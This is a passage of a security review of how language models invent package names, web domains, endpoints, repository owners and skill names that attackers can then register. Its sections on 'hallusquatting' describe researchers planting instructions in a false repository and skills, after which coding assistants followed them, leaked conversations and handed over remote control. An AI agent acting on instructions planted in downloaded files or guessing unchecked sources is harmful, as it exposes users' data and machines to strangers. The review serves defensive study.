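Most of these requests already contained the false name. Dasu and colleagues therefore show that models tend to fail on the same questions, but not that they would invent the same name if left to choose one. Still, many models could accept a false name that spreads among people, for instance through a mistaken tutorial.

Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly each of a model's weight matrices (large tables of the numbers it learns in training) influenced its preference for invented names over real ones. They then trained small additions to the five most influential matrices and left the rest of the model unchanged. The share of invented names fell from 44% to 15% on prompts that had often produced them before and were not used in the training.

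This suggests that many invented names have a common source in the model, since separate memorised mistakes would not disappear together. It is weaker evidence of where that source is, because the share still fell to about 22% on a sample of the same prompts when the researchers trained the additions on randomly chosen matrices. The effect on written code was much smaller, with the rate of invented names falling by only 12.8%. The experiment does not explain why a model produces one particular name.

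General theories of hallucination, such as that of Kalai and colleagues, also don't predict that five models will invent the same name. The same is true of the causes of hallucination listed in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026): contradictory training text, a training objective that rewards fluency more than truth, and small errors that build on one another as a model writes. All of these could still explain why a model invents names in the first place.

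None of these studies searched a model's training text for the names it later invented. Researchers could do this for some open models, whose training data is public. If a name appears there, perhaps in a faulty tutorial or an old forum post, the model may have copied a human mistake. If it doesn't, the model must have put the name together itself, and shared naming conventions would more likely explain why other models invent the same name.

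## When can invented web addresses and APIs be exploited?

Language models invent web addresses as well as packages, and an outsider can exploit such an address if nobody owns its domain. In the illustrative address admin.bank.example/login, the domain is bank.example. The domain's owner controls the subdomain before it ("admin") and the path after it ("/login"). If a real bank owns the domain and the model has invented only the subdomain or the path, the visitor sees an error message, and an attacker can't change that. If nobody owns the domain, an attacker can register it and create the subdomain and path in the model's answer.

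Some websites also let strangers claim a path. For example, a content delivery network can serve files from npm packages at addresses that include the package's name. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented package names in such addresses, depending on the model. Anyone who published a package under one of those names would control the file served at that address, even though the network owns the domain.

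### Why new domains get past filters

*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes domain registration as cheap and almost instant. A domain can also reach more people than a package can, because anyone may ask a chatbot where to log in to a bank, while few people outside software development install packages.

Many security filters block sites with a record of user reports or malicious activity. A domain that an attacker has just registered has no such record. Unit 42 saw attackers put malicious content on new domains within hours, and notes that they can delay detection by showing harmless pages to automated scanners. A filter that blocked every new domain would also block many legitimate ones.

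Phishing, the use of fake sites to steal passwords or payment details, often starts with an email that a filter or a cautious reader might recognize as suspicious. In phantom squatting, the victim instead gets the link from a model's answer to their question.

### What Unit 42 measured

Unit 42 built an automated system that wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. It gave them to two small, inexpensive models from 2025, which it does not name, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. The answers contained 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 809,455 (37.28%) led nowhere. From these, Unit 42 identified about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could claim.

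That last figure is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,630, had an unregistered domain. The others were invented subdomains (39.5%) or invented paths (49.7%) on domains that already had owners. Each address contains only one domain, so at most 87,630 domains should be open to registration. The larger figure may count subdomains separately.

Of the addresses one model produced, 44.6% were dead, compared with 27.5% for the other. But the second model invented whole domains more often, in 20.0% of its dead addresses. Based on the totals, roughly 5.5% of all its addresses had an unregistered domain, compared with about 3% for the first model, so it gave attackers more domains to register despite producing fewer dead links.

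Lowering the temperature, which makes output less random, did not eliminate dead addresses. Their share fell from 43.10% at a temperature of 1.5 to 32.52% at 0.7, but was no lower at 0.1 (34.64%).

Threat databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses (0.61%) as malicious, a share that hardly changed with temperature. Two thirds of these were linked to malware and 16.2% to phishing. These addresses are a separate problem from the unregistered domains because somebody had already put a site there. A model may have learned the address from its training text or guessed a name that an attacker had also thought of. Unit 42 does not separate these two cases.

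The study also defines two measures of how predictable an invented domain is. Persistence means that a model keeps giving the same domain at different temperatures, including the lowest. Agreement means that different models give the same domain in reply to the same prompt. Unit 42 publishes no overall rate for either measure, only results for individual domains that attackers later registered. Both models gave one of these domains at all three temperatures, and another came up in five of the six combinations of model and temperature.

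Those results come from a few selected cases, so they don't show how predictable invented domains usually are. Li and Gao found that their four models rarely invented the same domains.

### Domains that attackers registered later

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. It reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after its models first produced them. This table lists the cases it describes.

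| Brand imitated | Time from prediction to registration | What the attacker added to the brand's name |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Nothing (one letter is missing) |
| National postal service | 51 days | "app" |
| Sports betting company | 45 days | "login" |
| Another sports betting company | 40 days | A country or language code |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | The Spanish word for "companies" |
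| Commercial bank in the United Arab Emirates | The attacker was 11 months earlier | "business" |

Unit 42 presents the first case as its clearest evidence. On 8 March 2026, its system produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling the marketplace's. On 31 March, somebody registered the domain and, using a set of tools called Montana Empire, put up a copy of the marketplace to steal payment details. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. The attacker's server held the project folder of an AI coding assistant, and session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to build the fake marketplace.

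Unit 42 concludes that its own system and the attacker both reached the domain through a language model's predictions. The files show that an assistant helped write the software, but not that a model suggested the domain. Gurucul's *Montana Empire*, a notice from another security company, lists the domain, which is the marketplace's real name with one letter missing. An ordinary typosquatter could have chosen it without a model's help.

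The other names also follow a pattern that attackers used long before chatbots became popular. Kintis, Miramirkhani and Lever (2017), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, studied combosquatting, in which attackers register a brand's name joined to another word, such as "login". They analysed 468 billion domain lookup records from almost six years and found that abusive combosquatting grew every year. Almost 60% of the abusive domains lasted more than 1,000 days.

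Some of the six cases are weaker evidence than their lead times suggest. The same person registered both betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, so they amount to one decision by one attacker. Somebody had owned the European bank's domain before, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data instead of inventing it.

In the Emirati case, the attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, long before Unit 42's system produced it. Unit 42 takes this as confirmation that models and attackers arrive at the same names independently. If so, attackers can find such names without consulting a model. Unit 42 also argues that its two models could not have learned the malicious domains from training text, because both models came out before attackers registered the domains. But one of the models came out in June 2025, after the attacker had registered this domain.

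### How much the study proves

To show that models' errors influence which names attackers register, researchers would need to compare the models' names with similar brand-and-word names that no model had produced. If attackers registered the models' names much more often, the errors would be the likelier explanation. Unit 42 reports no such comparison, and it doesn't say how many of the watched domains attackers registered in total. If the five later registrations in the table were the only ones among 250,000 domains, the rate would be one in 50,000.

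The prompts, which Unit 42 calls adversarial, were also designed to make models fail by exploiting known weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept false premises. One prompt asked for the address of a payment testing service at the postal marketplace, as though such a service existed. Developers and coding agents may well ask similar questions, but the error rate from these prompts does not apply to everyday requests. The two models were small and cheap, and larger ones may do better.

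Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the result. Singh's *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* promotes the company's "Advanced Phantom Squatting Detectors", which use the same method of collecting invented addresses and watching for someone to register them.

The matches still matter to users because a model's answer can lead them to an attacker's site, however the attacker chose the name. The matches also show that defenders can use a model to anticipate some malicious registrations. Unit 42 does not report that anyone reached one of these sites through a model's answer.

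### Ordinary questions about login pages

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test with more natural questions. Netcraft, a company that detects phishing sites and gets them taken down, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. In one prompt, Netcraft wrote that the user had lost a bookmark.

The answers contained 97 distinct domains. The right brand owned 64 of them (66%), and unrelated businesses owned five (5%). The other 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without active content. An attacker could not register all 28, because parked domains already have owners, and Netcraft does not say how many were unregistered. Wrong domains were more common for smaller banks and credit unions than for global companies, probably because training data contains less text about them.

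Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they do not support its conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving the right domain 98 times and two different wrong domains once each. Two of the three distinct domains are wrong, but only 2% of the answers are. Unit 42's percentages have the same limitation because they also count distinct addresses.

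Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had answered a question about the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo with a link to a fake, placed above the link to the real page. The fake was a free page on Google Sites. Perplexity had selected an existing attack page rather than inventing an address. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) found that AI search engines tend to accept addresses presented as "official" without checking them. An attacker who exploits that tendency doesn't have to predict a model's errors, and a page on Google's domain also benefits from Google's good reputation.

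### Newer tests of web addresses

Later models still produce wrong domains when asked for many at once. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) asked four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishing sites often imitate. Answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 82% of its domains confirmed as the brand's own. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 77%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54%.

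The instruction to give exactly 50 domain names probably caused many of the errors. Mashood and Nabeel found the lowest accuracy for companies with few public domains, such as the network company Fastly and the games company Roblox. If a model can produce only ten real domains for a company, it has to invent the other 40 or return a shorter list than requested. When a person asks for one login page, the model doesn't have a long list to fill.

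Access to a search tool made the results less predictable. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score slightly, to 80%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 5% because the tool timed out for most brands and the model filled the list with plausible domains that did not exist. A failed search tool can therefore be worse than none if the model continues as though the search had worked.

Search does not prevent invented links in research reports either. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the sources that ten systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they probably never existed. For the two agents that write long research reports, the rate was 3.5% for OpenAI's and 13.3% for Google's.

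These figures count missing pages, most of which are probably on domains that somebody owns. If one in ten were on unregistered domains, as in Unit 42's data, attackers could claim about 0.3% to 1.3% of the cited links. This estimate is rough because the questions and models were different.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking their links, and fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. Like an existence check for packages, such a tool catches an invented address only until an attacker puts a page there.

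### Invented functions in real libraries

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one piece of software offers to others. Some APIs are functions in a library the developer has installed. Others are web services, which a program reaches by sending a request to an address called an endpoint. Models invent both kinds, with different security consequences.

AI models often invent functions in real libraries, but calling one usually just crashes the program, and an outsider can't supply the missing function.

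In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) gave models 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a specific function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted a call as valid if it matched the function's definition, including its required inputs. They compared the results with how often each function appeared in a large public collection of code.

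GPT-4o made valid calls for 93.66% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but only 38.58% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. Some failed calls used real functions with the wrong inputs, so the share of invented functions was lower than the share of failures.

Giving GPT-4o documentation raised its score on rare functions to 47.94%. But when Jain and colleagues gave a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, one document per task and half of the documents were irrelevant, its score on common functions fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. They got better results by looking up documentation only when the model's confidence seemed low or its output included a function that did not exist.

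Models do worst with functions they cannot have seen. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models on code from an internal project at the Chinese technology company Huawei. The models invented 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. Attackers cannot use the invented project functions for phantom squatting, because those functions belong inside the company's own code.

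### Invented endpoints

An invented endpoint is more dangerous if its domain is unregistered. An attacker who registers the domain receives whatever a program sends to the endpoint, which may include passwords or the secret keys that give access to an account. The program sends this data automatically, possibly every time it runs, whereas a fake login page relies on a person typing something in.

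Li and Gao measured how often an attacker could register a domain that appears in AI-written code. They extracted web addresses from code that four older models had written and asked a domain seller whether the unreachable domains were available. Between 1.67% and 3.35% were, depending on the model. A much larger share of the outside resources in the code, 13.33% to 23.27%, was missing from domains that did exist, and attackers usually couldn't exploit these cases.

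Some of the available domains had once belonged to real websites. GPT-4o-mini referred to the former website of a JavaScript library that still had 433 downloads a week. The owner had let the domain expire, and it was for sale. A buyer would receive visitors from old links as well as from the model's answers.

How a user phrases a request also affects the risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of available domains was 0.32% when Li and Gao asked plain programming questions and 4.58% when they told the model to recommend a package.

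*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented loss through an endpoint that a model supplied, though the model did not invent the address. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency. ChatGPT's first suggestions were harmless. The user then insisted on a particular trading platform that had no official trading API, and ChatGPT produced code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fake service. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the code.

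Scammers had created that service and promoted it on websites that developers use, including GitHub and Stack Exchange, where both people and models were likely to find it. They did not rely on a model to invent an address. Netcraft investigated the operation and found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI assistance.

Still, the case supports part of the argument about invented endpoints. The user wanted something that did not officially exist, and requests like that also lead models to invent names. The first version of the code did not run, and the user spent several rounds fixing it with ChatGPT without questioning the address. So at least some people act on a model's answer without checking it, even when they have time to.

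Chen and colleagues also measured how often models repeat malicious addresses. They wrote ordinary programming requests based on the content of known scam sites, and 4.24% of the code from four models contained a malicious address. A second set contained only prompts for which all four models had produced such code. Seven newer models did the same for 12.9% to 47.3% of those prompts, but because of how the prompts were selected, the higher range does not mean that models became less safe. None of these studies documents an attacker who claimed an endpoint that a model had invented and then received a program's data.

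### Outdated and vulnerable versions

A model can also weaken a program by recommending real software that is out of date. Li and Gao compared the JavaScript libraries in their models' answers with a list of known security flaws and found that between 4.58% and 6.97% of the versions were vulnerable. In the three programming languages whose registries mark abandoned packages, 2.59% to 4.69% of the recommended packages were marked as abandoned.

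An attacker can exploit a known flaw in a library by finding a website that uses the vulnerable version, without having to register anything. If a model keeps recommending the same old version, many sites may end up with the same flaw. Updating the library removes the flaw, but an invented package or domain has no correct version to update to.

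## What happens when a coding agent guesses where a repository or skill is?

A repository's address on GitHub, a website where developers share code, contains the name of the account that owns the repository and the repository's own name. People often mention only the repository's name, so a developer who tells a coding agent to clone a project (download a copy of its repository) may leave the agent to supply the owner. The agent can look the owner up. If it doesn't, its language model writes a plausible account name, and the agent tries to download whatever is at that address.

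In this form of hallusquatting, the project is real and the user has named it correctly, but the agent gets the owner's name wrong. As with an invented package, the error does no harm until a stranger claims the name, here by opening an account under it and creating a repository there with the project's name.

### Why downloaded text can be dangerous

An agent often reads the files it has downloaded to work out what to do next. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools to assemble massive botnets* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they process, so an attacker can plant commands in that text, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

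Most such attacks send the text to the victim, for instance by email. An attacker who plants it on a web page must wait for an agent to fetch that page, and few agents visit obscure pages. Spira and colleagues argue that hallusquatting removes this obstacle, because many people ask agents for popular projects and the agents' errors lead them to the attacker's text.

An agent is supposed to follow the text of a skill it downloads, so if it installs the wrong skill, it treats a stranger's text as guidance for its work. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Its May 2026 documentation describes a typical skill as a bundle of files, with a main file that explains what the skill does and how to use it. The bundle can also contain scripts.

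### How often models name the wrong owner

Spira and colleagues first tested the guesses of six models without the tools of a coding assistant. They gave each model a project's name and asked for the command to clone it, 100 times per project. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending list. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and were among the site's most popular.

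| Model | Wrong owner, recent projects | Wrong owner, old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

The models almost never declined to answer. Only 0.2% of replies about recent projects contained no address, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

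An attacker could not have used most of the wrong answers. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the owner was a nonexistent account that anyone could register. This share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Many of the other answers named a real but unrelated account. An outsider can't register such an account, but its holder could add a repository with the right name. Some answers pointed to a real repository that the user had not asked for, and a few contained a placeholder instead of an owner.

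The 92.4% figure is therefore broader than the hallucination rates for packages, which count only names that did not exist. The 27% figure is a better guide to the risk from strangers.

The models produced 1,616 distinct wrong addresses between them. Only 18 of these were both available to register and produced by at least two models, but two of the 18 came from all six models, about 200 times each.

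### Why new projects are the weak point

A model can't learn who owns a project created after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Spira and colleagues tested 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, and in 53 of them every answer was wrong.

The exceptions support the same explanation. On one project, Claude Opus 4.5 was always right and the other five models were always wrong. On another, Opus and GPT-5.2 were right at least 98% of the time while the other four never were. The researchers report that each model was right only about projects older than its cutoff. The project is the same in each comparison, so its popularity can't explain why only some models identified the owner correctly.

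Popularity may still explain part of the gap between the two groups. Each of the five old projects had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), so people have written about their owners many times. Agents might also guess wrong about a little-known project from 2015. The main comparison also includes no projects from 2019 to 2024, so it doesn't show how quickly the error rate falls as a project ages.

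The effect is much stronger than with packages, where newer topics made the models in Churilov's study only somewhat worse. With repository owners, the models went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Retraining would probably fix the errors on these ten projects, but a new model will have just as little information about projects that appear after its own cutoff. Users are likely to ask for a trending project while it is still too new to be in any model's training data.

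### What a web search changes

An agent that searches the web first doesn't have to rely on what the model learned in training. Spira and colleagues measured the difference this makes in Cursor CLI, a coding assistant operated by typed commands. They sent it 1,500 requests across three models, each to clone one of five projects, and 1,381 produced an address.

| | Right owner | Wrong owner |
|---|---|---|
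| The assistant searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| The assistant did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The assistant chose when to search, rather than the researchers assigning searches at random, so it may have searched more often for some kinds of request than for others. But that could hardly explain a gap this large, and the models also failed on most of the recent projects when the researchers queried them directly.

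Search did not help much with a project that shares its name with others. Even with a wording that worked well for most projects, all three models chose the wrong repository in roughly half the runs. In such a case, the agent would have to ask the user which project they meant.

The 93.4% also comes from a test in which the researchers had registered no false repositories, so it doesn't show how often an agent would choose correctly if a search returned both the original and a convincing copy.

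### How the product, the model and the wording matter

Google's Gemini CLI, another assistant that runs in a terminal, searched in only about 15% of 500 requests for the ten recent projects. It gave a wrong address in 47% of the runs, the right one in 11% and none in 43%. Spira and colleagues report that 82% of its addresses were wrong, a figure that counts only the runs that produced an address. Every right answer followed a search. In 26% of the runs, the assistant tried to clone from an account that a stranger could have registered, and it had not searched in any of those runs.

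Cursor CLI did much better on the same projects with most models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 named the wrong owner in at most 8% of the runs that produced an address, compared with 99.9% and 85.7% when the researchers queried them directly. Two newer Gemini models did about as well. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 such runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 71.5% of the time. It searched in only 31% of its runs, and it was right whenever it searched but never otherwise.

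Updating the product can change the result even if the model stays the same. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI searched in 5% to 15% of runs and never found the right owner of the one project tested. The April version searched in 95% of runs when told to clone that project, and its error rate was 5.6%. But when asked to print the clone command, it was still wrong 90% of the time.

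Small changes in wording had opposite effects on different models. These figures are averages over five projects, from 100 runs for each wording and model.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone" and the project's name | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" and the name | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
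| "Print a shell command to clone" and the name | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini. These two models may have treated a request to print a command as a writing task that needs no research, but the experiment did not test this. Asking what the command is worked better. On the project the researchers studied most closely, all three models then searched every time, and none was wrong in more than 5% of runs. Users have no obvious way of knowing that asking a question is safer than asking the model to print the answer.

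### Why assistants install the wrong skill

Spira and colleagues also studied ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, which offered more than 56,000 skills at the time. Each skill had a title for people to read and a separate short name for installation. When a user asked for a skill by its title, the assistant had to work out the short name.

The researchers asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (90.7%) it settled on a short name that nobody had registered, and in the other 13 it found the right skill. The researchers had chosen skills with the kinds of names that assistants tended to get wrong, so 90.7% is a poor estimate of the error rate for other skills in the marketplace.

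The problem affected several models and products. Four models made 40 attempts to install one of ClawHub's most popular skills. All failed, and 38 ended at the same unregistered name. In a test of three skills on OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, 85 of 90 trials ended at a name an attacker could have claimed.

The user's request and the marketplace's documents contained most of what the assistant needed, so a training cutoff does not explain these errors well. Part of the cause was the wording of an installation guide that ClawHub supplied to assistants, which led models to alter the name the user had given. When the researchers showed six models the guide and asked what command an assistant should run, the models gave the same wrong name in 48 of 60 trials (80%). With a reworded guide, they did so in 17 (28%). Ten of those 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which made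 the error every time with either version.

In a smaller test without the guide, the models no longer gave that name, but most suggested other wrong sources. The exception was a Gemini model that searched the web and found the right skill in all five trials.

A marketplace's own search can also fail. For three of the 14 skills, ClawHub's search ranked the researchers' copy first and did not include the original in its first ten results.

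These tests help explain the two error rates highlighted in the study's summary, "up to 85%" for repositories and "up to 100%" for skills. The 100% describes individual skills for which all ten trials failed. The 85% can't be the highest rate for any one repository, since most pairings of a recent project with a model reached 100%. It is closer to the 82% in Gemini CLI. Neither figure is an average, and the difference between them does not mean that skills are generally riskier than repositories.

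### Tests of the whole attack

An attack succeeds only if the agent gets the address wrong and then acts on what it downloads. To test both steps, Spira and colleagues registered the account that models most often gave as the owner of one popular project. They then asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub's Copilot Chat and Cline) to clone the project 20 times each.

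Every assistant downloaded the false repository in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant. These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 trials. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44% for the lowest and from about 41% to 85% for the highest. The results also come from a single project, for which the models often guessed the same wrong owner, so the attack might succeed much less often with another project.

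After the download, several assistants followed the researchers' test instructions, some at once and others only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project. No assistant refused because of what the files contained.

The tests with skills used five combinations of assistant and model, with ten trials each. Once the false skill was on the computer, it leaked the user's conversation in all 50 trials and gave the researchers remote control in 44 (88%). The six trials without remote control were all on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the only combination that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them. Because each combination had only ten trials, even ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

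Spira and colleagues conclude that attackers could use the method to assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. Their experiments, run on their own machines, support the individual steps. The size of such a network would depend on how many people ask agents for new projects by name alone and how long a false repository stayed online, neither of which the study measured.

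The skill tests also bypassed ClawHub's malware checks, because the researchers added the harmful instructions to a copy on their own computer.

### Precautions and vendors' responses

An ethics board at the researchers' institution approved the experiments. The skills the researchers published on ClawHub were working copies of the originals, so that anyone who installed one by accident would get what they had asked for. The team removed the skills afterwards. The false repository also held a copy of the real project. The team made the repository private between tests and deleted it at the end. The paper is inconsistent about where the harmful test instructions for the repository were. According to one passage, they were briefly in the registered repository, but the ethics appendix mentions only changes to downloaded copies.

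In *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the researchers notified vendors before publication and withheld details that attackers could reuse. The companies that replied did so between February and May 2026, and most did not accept the report as a vulnerability in their own product.

GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic replied that its programme for reporting security flaws excludes hallucinations and that the agents in the study were other companies' products. OpenAI and xAI also ruled the report out of scope for their programmes, though xAI's safety team later accepted it for evaluation. Cursor excluded it as a form of prompt injection. OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it.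 NanoClaw pointed out that it runs each agent in an isolated environment, which contained the damage.

Each company's reply is defensible for its own part of the system. GitHub can't tell from a new account's name that a model will recommend it, and a model's developer doesn't control whether another company's agent searches first. But OpenClaw's argument is weak here, because the assistant installed a different skill from the one the user chose to trust.

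Three companies were more receptive. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub agreed that altered names put users at risk, but noted that an attacker would also have to get past its security checks. It was considering reserving high-risk names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants confirm a skill's details before installing it.

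### What has changed since

ClawHub has since changed how people install skills. In OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the installation command took only a skill's short name. According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the current reference for ClawHub's commands, the command now also requires the owner's account. Someone who copies a skill's full address can no longer receive a stranger's skill just because the stranger has claimed a similar short name. OpenClaw does not connect the change to the study.

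This brings ClawHub closer to GitHub's system, where agents guessed the missing owner incorrectly. An assistant that knows only a skill's title still has to find out who published it. ClawHub's search now lists the owner beside each result, which the assistant can check. But OpenClaw notes that popularity has only a small influence on the ranking, so the first result may not be the established skill.

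ClawHub also allows names to be corrected after publication. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, when a publisher renames a skill, the old name redirects to the new one, so existing links keep working. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, a project or company can ask ClawHub's staff to reserve, transfer or quarantine a name that appears to belong to it. But someone has to notice the misleading name first, and by then an assistant may already have installed the skill.

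## Have attackers actually done this?

At least one attacker has published malware under a package name that language models had already invented. Churilov found the case in November 2026, when he checked which of the names hallucinated by his five models had since been registered. There is no evidence that this attacker took the name from a model's answers, or that anyone installed the package because a model recommended it. The evidence on web domains, including the fake marketplace built with Montana Empire, has the same gaps.

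Most of the other incidents that people call slopsquatting are something else. This table grades the main ones, in order of when they began.

| Case | Began | What it was | Did a model invent the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | December 2023 | A researcher's test | Yes, repeatedly |
| PhantomRaven | August 2025 | A campaign that resembles slopsquatting, by someone who denies malicious intent | Not shown |
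| PromptMink | September 2025 | Bait for coding agents | No, the attackers chose the names |
| react-codeshift | October 2025 | An accidental spread, until a researcher claimed the name | Almost certainly |
| One npm package in Churilov's data | After April 2026 | A malicious package under a hallucinated name | Yes |
| Flooding Dropper | August 2026 | A campaign that resembles slopsquatting | Not shown |

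### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

In late 2023 Lanyado noticed that models' installation instructions kept including a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist on PyPI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool of that name, but it comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado registered the name in December and uploaded an empty package. Lanyado reports that it received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months.

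Automated systems download new packages to copy them or scan them for malware, so a download doesn't always mean somebody wanted the package. To estimate how many of his downloads came from such systems, Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name, but he did not publish its download count. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure for huggingface-cli, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that it is unclear whether they came from AI-generated code.

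The second package helps to tell machines from people, but it can't show whether those people followed a model or made the mistake themselves. Someone who already knew the tool as huggingface-cli could easily have guessed that the package had the same name.

People also passed the mistake on. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), by February 2024 the installation instructions for a research project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba included Lanyado's package. Anyone who followed them would have installed it, even if they had never asked a model.

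Mistakes in documentation can lead to many downloads without any sign of AI involvement. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026), a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes a search for packages that npm documentation mentioned but nobody had published. Eriksen claimed 14 such names in July 2025 and had 128 by the following January. The packages together received 121,539 downloads in seven months.

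Three of the names accounted for 79% of those downloads, and all three were short names for real tools whose packages have longer names. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, received 48,356 downloads. The name huggingface-cli causes the same kind of confusion, so Lanyado's package might have attracted thousands of downloads even if no model had recommended it.

Lanyado's test shows that many people or automated systems will install a package under a plausible wrong name without noticing it is empty. It is weaker evidence of how many of them do so because a model suggested the name. The number of downloads also overstates the number of potential victims, because a company's build server may download the same package every time it runs.

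### An invented name that spread by copying

The best-documented case of an invented name spreading outside a laboratory began with a single update to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The update added 47 AI-written skills for coding agents. At least two of them contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a tool that did not exist. According to *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026), the name appears to be a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

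By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. About 100 were copies of the original repository that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was major.

Other people could get the invented name from the skill files, even if their own models never produced it. Even a name that a model invents only once can keep reaching new users if it ends up in a file that people copy and agents follow. An attacker can also find it by searching public code, without questioning a model.

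The skills used npx, an npm tool that runs a package and offers to download it first if it isn't on the computer. Eriksen's placeholder received about 74 downloads on the day he published it, a normal number from scanners and mirrors. Over the next five days it received 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the skills, because downloads of other unused packages he had claimed usually fell to zero after the first day.

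That explanation is plausible, but the download counts do not show who ran the command. Some of the 12 could have come from late scanners or people trying out the skill. At the same pace, the package would receive about 220 downloads in three months, less than 1% of what Lanyado reported. This suggests that an invented name attracts far more installations when it is also the everyday name of a popular tool.

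Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did. But for about three months, anyone could have registered it and supplied code to every agent that followed those instructions.

### Campaigns with suspicious names

PhantomRaven was the first large campaign that researchers linked to slopsquatting. Koi Security (2025) reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and wrote that the attackers chose the names to exploit hallucinations. But the report gives no example of a model recommending one of the names, and it doesn't describe a test in which the company asked models for packages.

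One of the packages was called unused-imports. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A model could well shorten the name, but so could a person, because ESLint lets users leave out "eslint-plugin-" when they list add-ons in a settings file. The short form therefore appears in many real projects, where both people and models can learn it.

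Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, describe another 88 packages published between November 2025 and February 2026. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but some of their examples point to other explanations. They suggest that one set of names relied on developers forgetting a prefix. Another set imitated a company's private packages, as in dependency confusion attacks.

There is also doubt about whether PhantomRaven was an attack. After Misal and Raj published their report on the website of the security company Endor Labs, the packages' author contacted the company and denied malicious intent. They said the packages collected information to show organisations that they were vulnerable, as evidence for a responsible disclosure or a reward. Misal and Raj found no sign the packages had sent out passwords or other secrets, and they softened the wording of their report.

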